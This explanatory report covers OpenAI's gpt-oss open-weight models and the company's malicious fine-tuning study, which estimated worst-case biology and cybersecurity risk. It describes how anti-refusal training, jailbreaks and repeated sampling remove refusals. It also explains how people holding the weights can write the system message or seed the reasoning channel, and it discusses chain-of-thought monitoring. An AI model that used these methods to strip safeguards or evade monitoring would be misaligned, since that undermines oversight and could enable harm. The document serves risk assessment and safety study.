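# OpenAI's research case for releasing gpt-oss, and what outside researchers did with it

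## What OpenAI released and what it said researchers would gain

gpt-oss is a pair of language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its output depends on billions of numbers, the parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main commercial models on its own servers and sells access to them. It put the weights of gpt-oss online instead. A model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. OpenAI had given away other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but it had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

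In its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI listed many reasons for the release, including safety research. How much researchers could do with the models depends on what OpenAI released.

### The two models

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b (120b for short), has 116.8 billion parameters, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b (20b), has 20.9 billion. Both read and write text only. They share a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, a component called the router scores every expert based on the model's current internal state, and the four experts with the highest scores process the token. A softmax function turns these scores into proportions that add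 up to one, and the layer combines the four outputs in those proportions. Each layer of 120b has 128 experts, so the model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters, about 4 percent, on any one token. This makes it much faster and cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters on every token.

All the parameters must still fit in memory. 120b's would take up about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. OpenAI stored the expert weights in a compressed number format called MXFP4, which uses 4.25 bits per parameter, and ran the later stages of training with the weights compressed. The experts hold more than 90 percent of the parameters, so the download shrinks to 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and 120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. 20b runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

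| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer (active per token) | 128 (4) | 32 (4) |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |
| Closest OpenAI hosted model, by its own tests | o4-mini | o3-mini |

OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, commercially or not. It also added its own usage policy. The right to redistribute is the useful part for researchers, because a group that trains a modified gpt-oss can publish the result for others to check.

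### How OpenAI trained them

OpenAI trained the models in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the models learned to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI first filtered out some harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse them.

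OpenAI then turned the base models into assistants through two stages of further training, called fine-tuning. One stage was supervised, which means the developer adjusts the model's weights to make responses like a set of good examples more likely. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI used techniques similar to those behind o3, at that time its strongest reasoning model on most of the tests it reported. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before its answer. Users of gpt-oss can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher settings produce longer chains and usually better answers. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, 120b without tools scored 50 percent at low effort and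 92.5 percent at high.

OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method it had published in 2024, to teach the models to refuse dangerous requests. Developers using this method train a model on the content of their safety policies and teach it to reason about those policies in its chain of thought before it answers. When asked for illicit advice, the model should reason for a few lines about which rule applies and then refuse.

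Anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away. OpenAI acknowledged this in the model card, and said that it could not add protections or revoke access after release. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability in one of these areas if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would have to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI found that 120b, as released, was below High in all three areas. It also ran malicious fine-tuning (MFT), a test in which its staff trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields.

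### Roles, channels and the instruction hierarchy

Both models need their input in a format that OpenAI calls harmony. In this format, a conversation is one string of text, with special tokens separating the messages. Every message has a role that identifies its source: system (the top-level settings), developer (whoever builds an application on the model), user, assistant (the model itself), or tool (such as a web browser that the model can operate). Messages from the model also have a channel, which marks who should see them. The chain of thought goes into the analysis channel, calls to a developer's functions go into commentary, and the reply for the user goes into final.

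OpenAI included an example conversation in the model card's appendix. The system message gives the date, sets reasoning to low and lists the valid channels. The developer message specifies a friendly tone and describes a weather lookup function, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first notes in the analysis channel that it needs the function, then sends the function a message in the commentary channel with the city as the input.

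OpenAI trained the models to rank these roles, an approach it calls the instruction hierarchy. The order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Using examples of conflicting messages, OpenAI trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. This was meant to let a company hosting gpt-oss set limits that its customers' applications could not lift, and to let those applications set limits for their users. On tests where a user tries to extract a secret password or override a system message, OpenAI found that both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, one of its hosted models, and it did not know why. On known jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get around refusals, the models did about as well as o4-mini.

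A person who runs the weights controls the entire string. They can write the system message, put a label where it does not belong, or begin the analysis channel with their own reasoning for the model to continue. Hosted services normally assemble the string themselves, and customers cannot edit it directly. Researchers also need the correct layout to get meaningful results. OpenAI warned in the documentation for its harmony software that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format.

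### What OpenAI kept back

Besides the weights, OpenAI published the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the harmony software and example code for running the models. It did not release the training data or training code. United Nations University, drawing the usual distinction, described gpt-oss as open-weight but not open source in the traditional sense. OpenAI also withheld the base models and the versions it had fine-tuned for dangerous capability.

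Without the data, outside researchers cannot trace a behaviour to the documents that produced it or check whether a test's questions were in the training set. They also cannot repeat the pre-training without the biology filter to measure the filter's effect. Without the code and the rewards, they cannot rerun the training with one ingredient changed, which is the cleanest way to learn what effect each ingredient has. They also have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it trained the chain of thought, which is the basis for one of its main research claims.

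The missing base models matter for a similar reason. According to VentureBeat, some researchers prize base models because their output is more varied and because their unaligned behaviour can reveal how a model stores knowledge from its training data. Safety researchers can also compare a model before and after post-training to see what the safety training changed, but OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of gpt-oss. Morris, an outside researcher, later tried to return gpt-oss-20b to something close to its original state.

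Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, believed OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known architectural components to avoid leaking intellectual property. If he is right, gpt-oss may differ in structure from OpenAI's best models of the time. Its post-training, however, is closer to theirs. OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss has a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT because the reinforcement learning was similar. Both points affect how well gpt-oss can stand in for OpenAI's closed models.

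### The research claims

OpenAI made four statements about research that outsiders can check against what happened afterwards.

1. **The models would speed up safety work elsewhere.** In the announcement OpenAI hoped they would "help accelerate safety training and alignment research across the industry". Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The sentence names no project and no measure of success. The model card has one concrete suggestion, that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they run into. Evidence for this claim would be published safety work that used gpt-oss, and stronger evidence would be work that could not have used another model.

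2. **The untouched chain of thought would let others study monitoring.** CoT monitoring means reading a model's reasoning text to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI said it had put no direct supervision on the reasoning of either model, because a model that training penalises for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. It hoped that outsiders would "research and implement their own CoT monitoring systems". The announcement includes an example of what unsupervised reasoning looks like. Under an instruction never to say the word "5" in any form, 120b used both the numeral and the word freely in its chain of thought while it worked out how to avoid them, and its answers to the user contained neither. OpenAI told developers not to show raw reasoning to users, since it can contain false or harmful content.

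3. **The fine-tuning test would guide other developers.** Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on malicious fine-tuning, hoped that their approach could "serve as useful guidance for estimating harm from future open-weight releases". They pointed out that developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe prompts, which says little about the same model after an attacker has retrained it. This claim concerns a method, and other companies could adopt the method without ever touching gpt-oss. Its test is whether they did.

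4. **The public challenge would leave something behind.** Red-teaming is deliberate probing of a system for failures. OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and according to Infosecurity Magazine the contest covered the smaller model, 20b. At its end, the announcement promised, OpenAI would "publish a report and open-source an evaluation data set" built from validated findings.

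In the last of these, OpenAI promised two specific documents, and keeping that promise depended only on OpenAI. The others are hopes about what other people would do, so they could fail through no fault of OpenAI's, or come true largely because the models were popular for other reasons. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was even vaguer in remarks that Goldman quoted. He was "quite hopeful that this release will enable new kinds of research" and new kinds of products.

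### The other reasons

Competition was probably the most pressing of these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open reasoning model that performed well at a much lower cost, and other Chinese developers followed, among them Alibaba with its Qwen models and Moonshot AI with Kimi. Altman conceded that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models. OpenAI described gpt-oss to reporters as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Goldman judged it to be clearly a strategic response to the competition as well, and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish benchmark comparisons with the Chinese models. (It did compare gpt-oss with them on biological risk, where the question was how much danger the release would add.)

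Organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company, or must keep it inside a country's borders, can run gpt-oss on their own machines. OpenAI worked with early partners, including AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, on uses such as running the models on the partners' premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data. OpenAI also said in its announcement that open models would lower barriers for emerging markets, sectors short of resources and smaller organisations that cannot afford proprietary models.

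OpenAI also made a geopolitical case for the release. It wrote in the announcement that wide use of capable American models "helps expand democratic AI rails", meaning that other countries would build their AI systems on technology from a democracy. OpenAI expanded on this in a policy post from the same day, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which called AI models a form of soft power and offered gpt-oss to governments through the OpenAI for Countries programme. The company hoped that undecided "swing states" would choose "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". Its policy newsletter, OpenAI Global Affairs (2025), added an economic argument in *Open Weights and Open Gates*, citing a Harvard estimate that open-source software is worth nearly $9 trillion to those who use it. The policy post mentions academic research once, in a summary of what the White House, in its AI Action Plan, hoped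 open-weight models would support, and does not mention safety research.

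## How OpenAI tested the worst misuse of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not patch or recall gpt-oss after releasing it, so it used malicious fine-tuning (MFT) before the release to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse, trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, and measured how capable it became.

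OpenAI wanted to know how the retrained model compared with models people could already use, and how much an outsider could gain by doing similar training after the release. The threshold was High capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No test measures that level directly, because it depends on what a person could do in the real world with the model's help. OpenAI therefore relied on test scores and a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both fields. If gpt-oss scored no better than o3 even after hostile training, it was probably below High as well.

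The margin below OpenAI's threshold for High capability was smallest in biology. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High in biology and chemistry. It put all its models well below High in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues did no hostile training in the framework's remaining area, AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in that area if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would as an assistant. gpt-oss was far from that level, and its original training had already included many software and research tasks, so they expected little improvement from more training of that kind.

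### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in a dangerous field, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The release would not change much for someone who could, because they would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

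The assumed attacker's seven-figure budget is large even compared with the cost of training gpt-oss itself. OpenAI reported that the training run for 120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Compared with a developer, the attacker is probably held back less by the price of one training run than by a lack of data, expertise and money for all the experiments that come before it.

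Wallace and colleagues gave this attacker the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models and some of the company's internal data. They kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort throughout. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, because it improves skills while largely preserving the way a model reasons. Most real attackers would have worse tools. Some of the biology data also took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have, so the test probably overstates what a novice could achieve alone. The result is not a strict upper limit, though, since an effort with more resources could have used more data or more elaborate software around the model.

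Wallace and colleagues ran the test only on gpt-oss-120b, using a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended. They described it as similar in ability to the release version, which OpenAI used in the model card, but warned that the numbers are not exactly comparable, so a difference of a point or two between the documents may not be meaningful.

### Removing the refusals

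An attacker would first have to stop gpt-oss from refusing dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues did this with anti-refusal training, a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts.

After light tuning of the training settings, the model refused close to 0 percent of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The benchmark scores matter because fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and a compliant model that has lost them is of little use to an attacker.

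The result was unsurprising, because earlier researchers had removed safeguards from other open-weight models with supervised fine-tuning, and "uncensored" versions of several were already circulating. Outsiders later made versions of gpt-oss that don't refuse requests, too. OpenAI had used the same kind of training on its own hosted models to measure what they could do without refusals. Refusals therefore don't protect against anyone willing to retrain gpt-oss, and the risk depends on what the model can do without them.

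### Training for biology

The biology run combined reinforcement learning with a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. During each attempt, the model could reason, search, read the results and reason again before answering. gpt-oss could already browse, so the training was meant to make it better at browsing.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on public collections of biology and chemistry questions and on internal sets covering organic chemistry and practical laboratory know-how. They also used the anti-refusal prompts and the browsing data OpenAI had collected to train Deep Research, its tool for writing researched reports. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. So the researchers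 had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

Some of this training material was similar to the tests. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, helped create both the know-how data and two of the tests. One public training set came from the same collection as another test. This similarity can raise the model's scores, which would be a flaw in an ordinary benchmark result but is the safer direction for error in a worst-case estimate.

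### What the biology tests measure

OpenAI cannot directly test whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, so it used four tests of knowledge and skills that the novice would need. Most of what these tests cover is harmless in itself.

The multiple-choice tacit knowledge test, written with Gryphon Scientific, covers things that people in a field know but seldom write down. According to OpenAI, finding some answers would require tracking down the people who wrote a paper or knowing people in the field, and other answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI never published the questions, so the models cannot have seen them in training. The most common answer among experts with doctorates was right on 80 percent of the questions. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent.

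In the long-form test, also from Gryphon Scientific, models write full answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. This is the only one of the four tests with openly dangerous questions, and the only one on which the safety-trained gpt-oss often refused to answer. Experts score about 20 percent.

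ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset as short-answer questions, which are harder because the model cannot pick from a list. Each question introduces a serious error into a common published protocol and describes the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline. The paper and the model card both give 54 percent as the main expert score, but Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile in the paper, while OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus in the model card. The median expert scored 42 percent.

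ProtocolQA's protocols are online, so a model may already have seen them. OpenAI therefore built TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues used for the first time in this test. Experts wrote out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they changed several steps. They then described what would go wrong if someone did a step badly, such as preparing a tissue sample improperly. After checks, 52 protocols remained, with three questions each. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and the models were given the same 52 questions. The 80th percentile expert scored 36.4 percent.

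### Biology results

Wallace and colleagues reported these scores, in percent:

| | Tacit knowledge | Long-form biorisk | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120b before MFT | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| 120b, anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| 120b, anti-refusal and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| 120b, anti-refusal, browsing and biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
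| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, anti-refusal and browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from making the model comply and giving it a browser. On the long-form test, anti-refusal training alone raised the score from zero, when the model refused everything, to 62.5. On the tacit knowledge test, the browser added 8.4 points and the biology data added 0.3. The full treatment barely improved the two troubleshooting scores, raising ProtocolQA by 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108, and TroubleshootingBench by 2.7. The specially built data targeted finding faults in an experiment, but the model still fell far short of the experts.

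The steps that helped most, removing the refusals and attaching a search tool, do not need OpenAI's private biology data. Someone with far less than a seven-figure budget could probably do both, and would then have a large part of the measured gain.

The hostile version did not meaningfully outperform o3. It was 11 points behind on ProtocolQA, 6.5 behind on TroubleshootingBench, and about level on the long-form test. OpenAI's accounts of the tacit knowledge test conflict. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their model beat o3 by one point, but in the scores they reported, o3 was ahead by 1.2, and OpenAI's model card named o3 as the best performer. The difference is tiny either way, but the conflict makes gpt-oss's only reported win over o3 on a biology test doubtful.

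The o3 in this comparison was also a version without refusals. Wallace and colleagues used it to approximate what an attacker could already get from a closed model, either by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

The results against open-weight models were more mixed. R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, and Qwen3 Thinking both scored higher than the hostile gpt-oss on the long-form test, though within the margin of error. Kimi K2 came within about a point of gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. gpt-oss led R1-0528 by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and led all three models by at least 7 points on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found the TroubleshootingBench lead statistically significant even for the version before MFT, although a 7-point lead on 52 questions is only about four more right answers.

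Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI wrote in the model card that they had caught up enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. By the scores above, they made a real difference only on tacit knowledge, where the hostile gpt-oss would otherwise have led R1-0528 by 7 points. R1-0528 was already the best of the three on the two troubleshooting tests.

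In these tests, the three competing models had no browser and had not been trained for misuse. For the long-form questions, Wallace and colleagues got past the models' refusals by using jailbreaks and sampling repeatedly until a model answered. They acknowledged that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those models, so gpt-oss's lead may be smaller than it looks.

They also tested whether using more computing power to answer each question would help. They used a method called consensus, in which many copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is chosen. Adding copies did not raise the scores on tacit knowledge.

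### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates risks from new biotechnology and that brought four tests of its own. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens chosen by experts. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods, and World-class Biology (WCB) has 70 open questions on expertise that few people have. The fourth, a test of virology troubleshooting, normally includes images. gpt-oss cannot read images, so all the models took a text-only version with 101 questions.

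Averaged over the four, Wallace and colleagues found that the hostile versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. For browsing they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool whose makers had implied that it runs on R1. The comparison is therefore with somebody else's product, and OpenAI conceded in the model card that the browsing set-up for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues reported these scores for the three tests other than virology:

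| | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120b, anti-refusal training | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| 120b, anti-refusal and browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| 120b, anti-refusal, browsing and biology data | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| R1-0528 without browsing | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, anti-refusal and browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

Here too, the extra biology data barely improved scores, and on two of these tests the model did slightly worse with it. The browser helped much more, especially on WCB, where many questions depend on rare facts that a search might find. The hostile gpt-oss scored higher than o3 on HPCT and MBCT, which cover pathogens and standard methods, but 7 points lower on WCB, a split that the average doesn't show.

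In the model card, OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings less favourably for gpt-oss. It wrote that the hostile version was generally better than R1-0528 but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". That summary covers SecureBio's long-form biological design tasks, agentic tests and manual probing as well as its automated tests, which may explain why the two descriptions differ.

SecureBio has used HPCT, MBCT and the virology test on later systems. One pre-release model has since scored higher on the virology test than any other model SecureBio had tried.

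### The effect of halving the biology data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Fine-tuning can't bring out what a model never learned, although an attacker can try to teach the model that knowledge. OpenAI had filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss with the same filters it used for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and had used only about half of each of several biology datasets.

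Wallace and colleagues tested whether downsampling the biology data had an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been downsampled in this way. They first gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training to make the comparison fair. The two models do about equally well on general benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME, so gpt-oss should have done worse at biology if the downsampling had worked. Instead, it was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

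They cautiously inferred that, because halving the data hurt the model so little, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also listed as a limitation that putting the filtered documents back could improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. The comparison doesn't show which is right, because it tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data, not of restoring the documents OpenAI removed altogether. It also covers only two models, which differ in other ways. A clean experiment would train the same model twice and change only the data.

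### Training for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from a different kind of attacker: advanced groups that use AI to automate their operations and run many more of them. To enable this, a model would have to carry out attacks largely by itself, rather than just help a human write code.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, exercises where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. CTFs suit reinforcement learning because software can check whether the model has found the flag. OpenAI sorted public challenges from competitions by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional levels, and left some unsorted. The 264 training challenges came from every group except the professional one, which the researchers kept for the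 final test. They used Cybench, another public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training.

The model worked in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, with common security tools already installed. It could also browse the web, where players often publish solutions to old CTFs. To keep the model from looking up answers, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every website with solutions or source code and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag and nearly all pages that contained the challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

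### Cybersecurity results

The training raised the score on professional CTFs only slightly, within the error bars of the original model's score. In the model card, OpenAI put the further-trained version 3 percentage points below o3. This was the ordinary public version of o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time on these tests.

Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons. The two measures that had raised the biology scores did not help here. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped with the task only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools, dropping promising approaches too early, or guessing the flag instead of continuing to work, and had little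 to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and 264 more exercises did not fix these problems.

They then tried other ways to raise gpt-oss's score. They had a precursor of o3 solve training challenges and fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful solutions, once in their original form and once after gpt-oss had reworded them. Neither version helped. In another method, gpt-oss proposed several next steps at each point and chose the one it judged best. None of these methods improved the score by more than four percentage points.

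The harder test was a set of five cyber ranges, small simulated computer networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In one, the model must break into an online shop by exploiting several weaknesses in turn and moving between machines. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided.

OpenAI also ran the ranges with hints, which gave the model a rough plan of the attack, but its two accounts of the results seem to conflict. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model scored 0 percent unless it had hints, which implies that some succeeded with them. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that no model could solve any scenario even with hints. It did not explain the difference. The unaided result matters most for the High threshold, and in both documents no model succeeded without hints.

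Wallace and colleagues reasoned that a good score on such tests would not prove High capability, but a poor one is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. By that reasoning, the zeros suggest that the models lack those skills. But because every model scored zero, the unaided ranges cannot distinguish gpt-oss from o3 or show whether the hostile training brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

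### How many attempts would an attacker need?

An attacker often needs to succeed only once. OpenAI therefore scored the CTFs by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

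pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1, a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time. Twelve attempts give 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent.

In the model card, OpenAI ran every challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly selected runs succeeds. This is generous to the model, because a challenge it solves in just one of the 16 runs counts as 75 percent solved.

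An attacker with patience could go far beyond 12. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. They could not simply use the formula above, because measured scores rise more slowly than it predicts. They fitted a curve with one more number in it, α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the same as the simple formula when α is 1, but when α is less than 1, k attempts count as only k^α independent ones. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts count as 10, and a model with p = 0.1 reaches 65 percent instead of the almost 100 percent that the simple formula gives.

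Wallace and colleagues described α as a measure of how far attempts resemble one another. A model that misreads a challenge once will probably misread it again, so a retry helps less than an independent attempt would. But the curve would flatten even if every attempt were independent, because it averages over challenges of different difficulty. For example, if a model solves one challenge in 60 percent of attempts and never solves another, its average success rate is 30 percent. The simple formula with p at 0.3 predicts 83 percent after five attempts. The model will actually solve the easier challenge 99 percent of the time and the harder one never, for an average of 49 percent. More attempts cannot raise that average above 50 percent. Later attempts add little because the challenges still unsolved are mostly ones that the model nearly always fails. The fitted α cannot separate this effect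 from the similarity between attempts.

For this reason 367 is a rough figure, and Wallace and colleagues called their own method naive. Their curve approaches 100 percent regardless of the data. If the model can't solve some professional challenges at all, its true score will level off lower, possibly before 75 percent. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data if the curve rests on about as many runs as the model card's scores, which used 16, because 367 is about 23 times that number.

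The number of attempts needed also depends on the target success rate. Wallace and colleagues took 50 percent as the level of a human professional. Solving 50 percent of the challenges takes half as many independent attempts as solving 75 percent, so on their curve the model would reach 50 percent after at most 184 attempts, and fewer if α is below 1.

Whether needing hundreds of attempts would stop an attacker depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses can work on a private copy, where failed attempts use only computing time, and Wallace and colleagues thought a well-resourced group could make that many. Hundreds of failed attempts to break into a live system would probably alert the people who run it.

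### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that 120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best tools. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add little risk beyond what existing models already made possible, though they warned that their measurements were noisy. Their judgement about this added risk, called marginal risk, became the most disputed part of the exercise. OpenAI had also sent the method to outside experts before the release. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations.

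The results support the claim about High capability better in biology than in cybersecurity, at least in the comparison with o3. On troubleshooting, where OpenAI gave the most weight to the expert scores, the gpt-oss model trained for misuse scored clearly below both o3 and the experts. In cybersecurity it nearly matched o3, so the conclusion depends on o3 having been far below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues slightly changed the paper's central claim before it appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In August 2025, they had written that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Unlike the earlier statement about OpenAI's decision, this is a claim about the world that outsiders can dispute.

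By then, OpenAI had relied on the test a second time. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content using a policy the user supplies. The company reasoned in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* that the earlier worst-case estimate also covered these models, because it had trained them without any additional biological or cybersecurity data.

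## What outside reviewers checked and what the test leaves uncertain

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning method before it ran the final experiments: METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. Their advice improved the test in several ways. But OpenAI limited what they could propose, and it never published a clear statement of what would count as High capability, which METR had pressed for hardest.

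### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and a description of its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. It also held a one-hour question session with the researchers. The results in the draft were preliminary and came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. According to METR, OpenAI also shared transcripts of o4-mini's test runs after the hostile training.

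Because the review came early, the reviewers could still change the experiments, but they were mostly judging a plan. METR later read the published paper to see what OpenAI had done with its advice. SecureBio tested the retrained gpt-oss, but METR reported no testing of its own on that model.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to concern catastrophic risk, and it had to either draw more dangerous capability out of the model or add an evaluation. It also had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, using data the company could obtain. The deadline probably excluded anything as slow as a laboratory trial with novices, which would come closest to measuring High capability.

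METR took no position on whether OpenAI should release the weights and did not try to assess the model's overall abilities. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which someone with far less money could use as a starting point.

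METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR said this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its description of how OpenAI responded to its request for clear thresholds had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the mention because OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so readers cannot see how OpenAI's wording changed on the subject where METR was least satisfied.

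### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers together. It said it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled as high urgency. METR made 17 of the 22 and gave six of them that label. It understood from the model card that OpenAI had adopted nine of its 17, but its own tally adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
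|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capability | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

The missing recommendation is probably the request for clear High criteria. METR called it partially addressed and left it out of the total, while OpenAI listed it as implemented.

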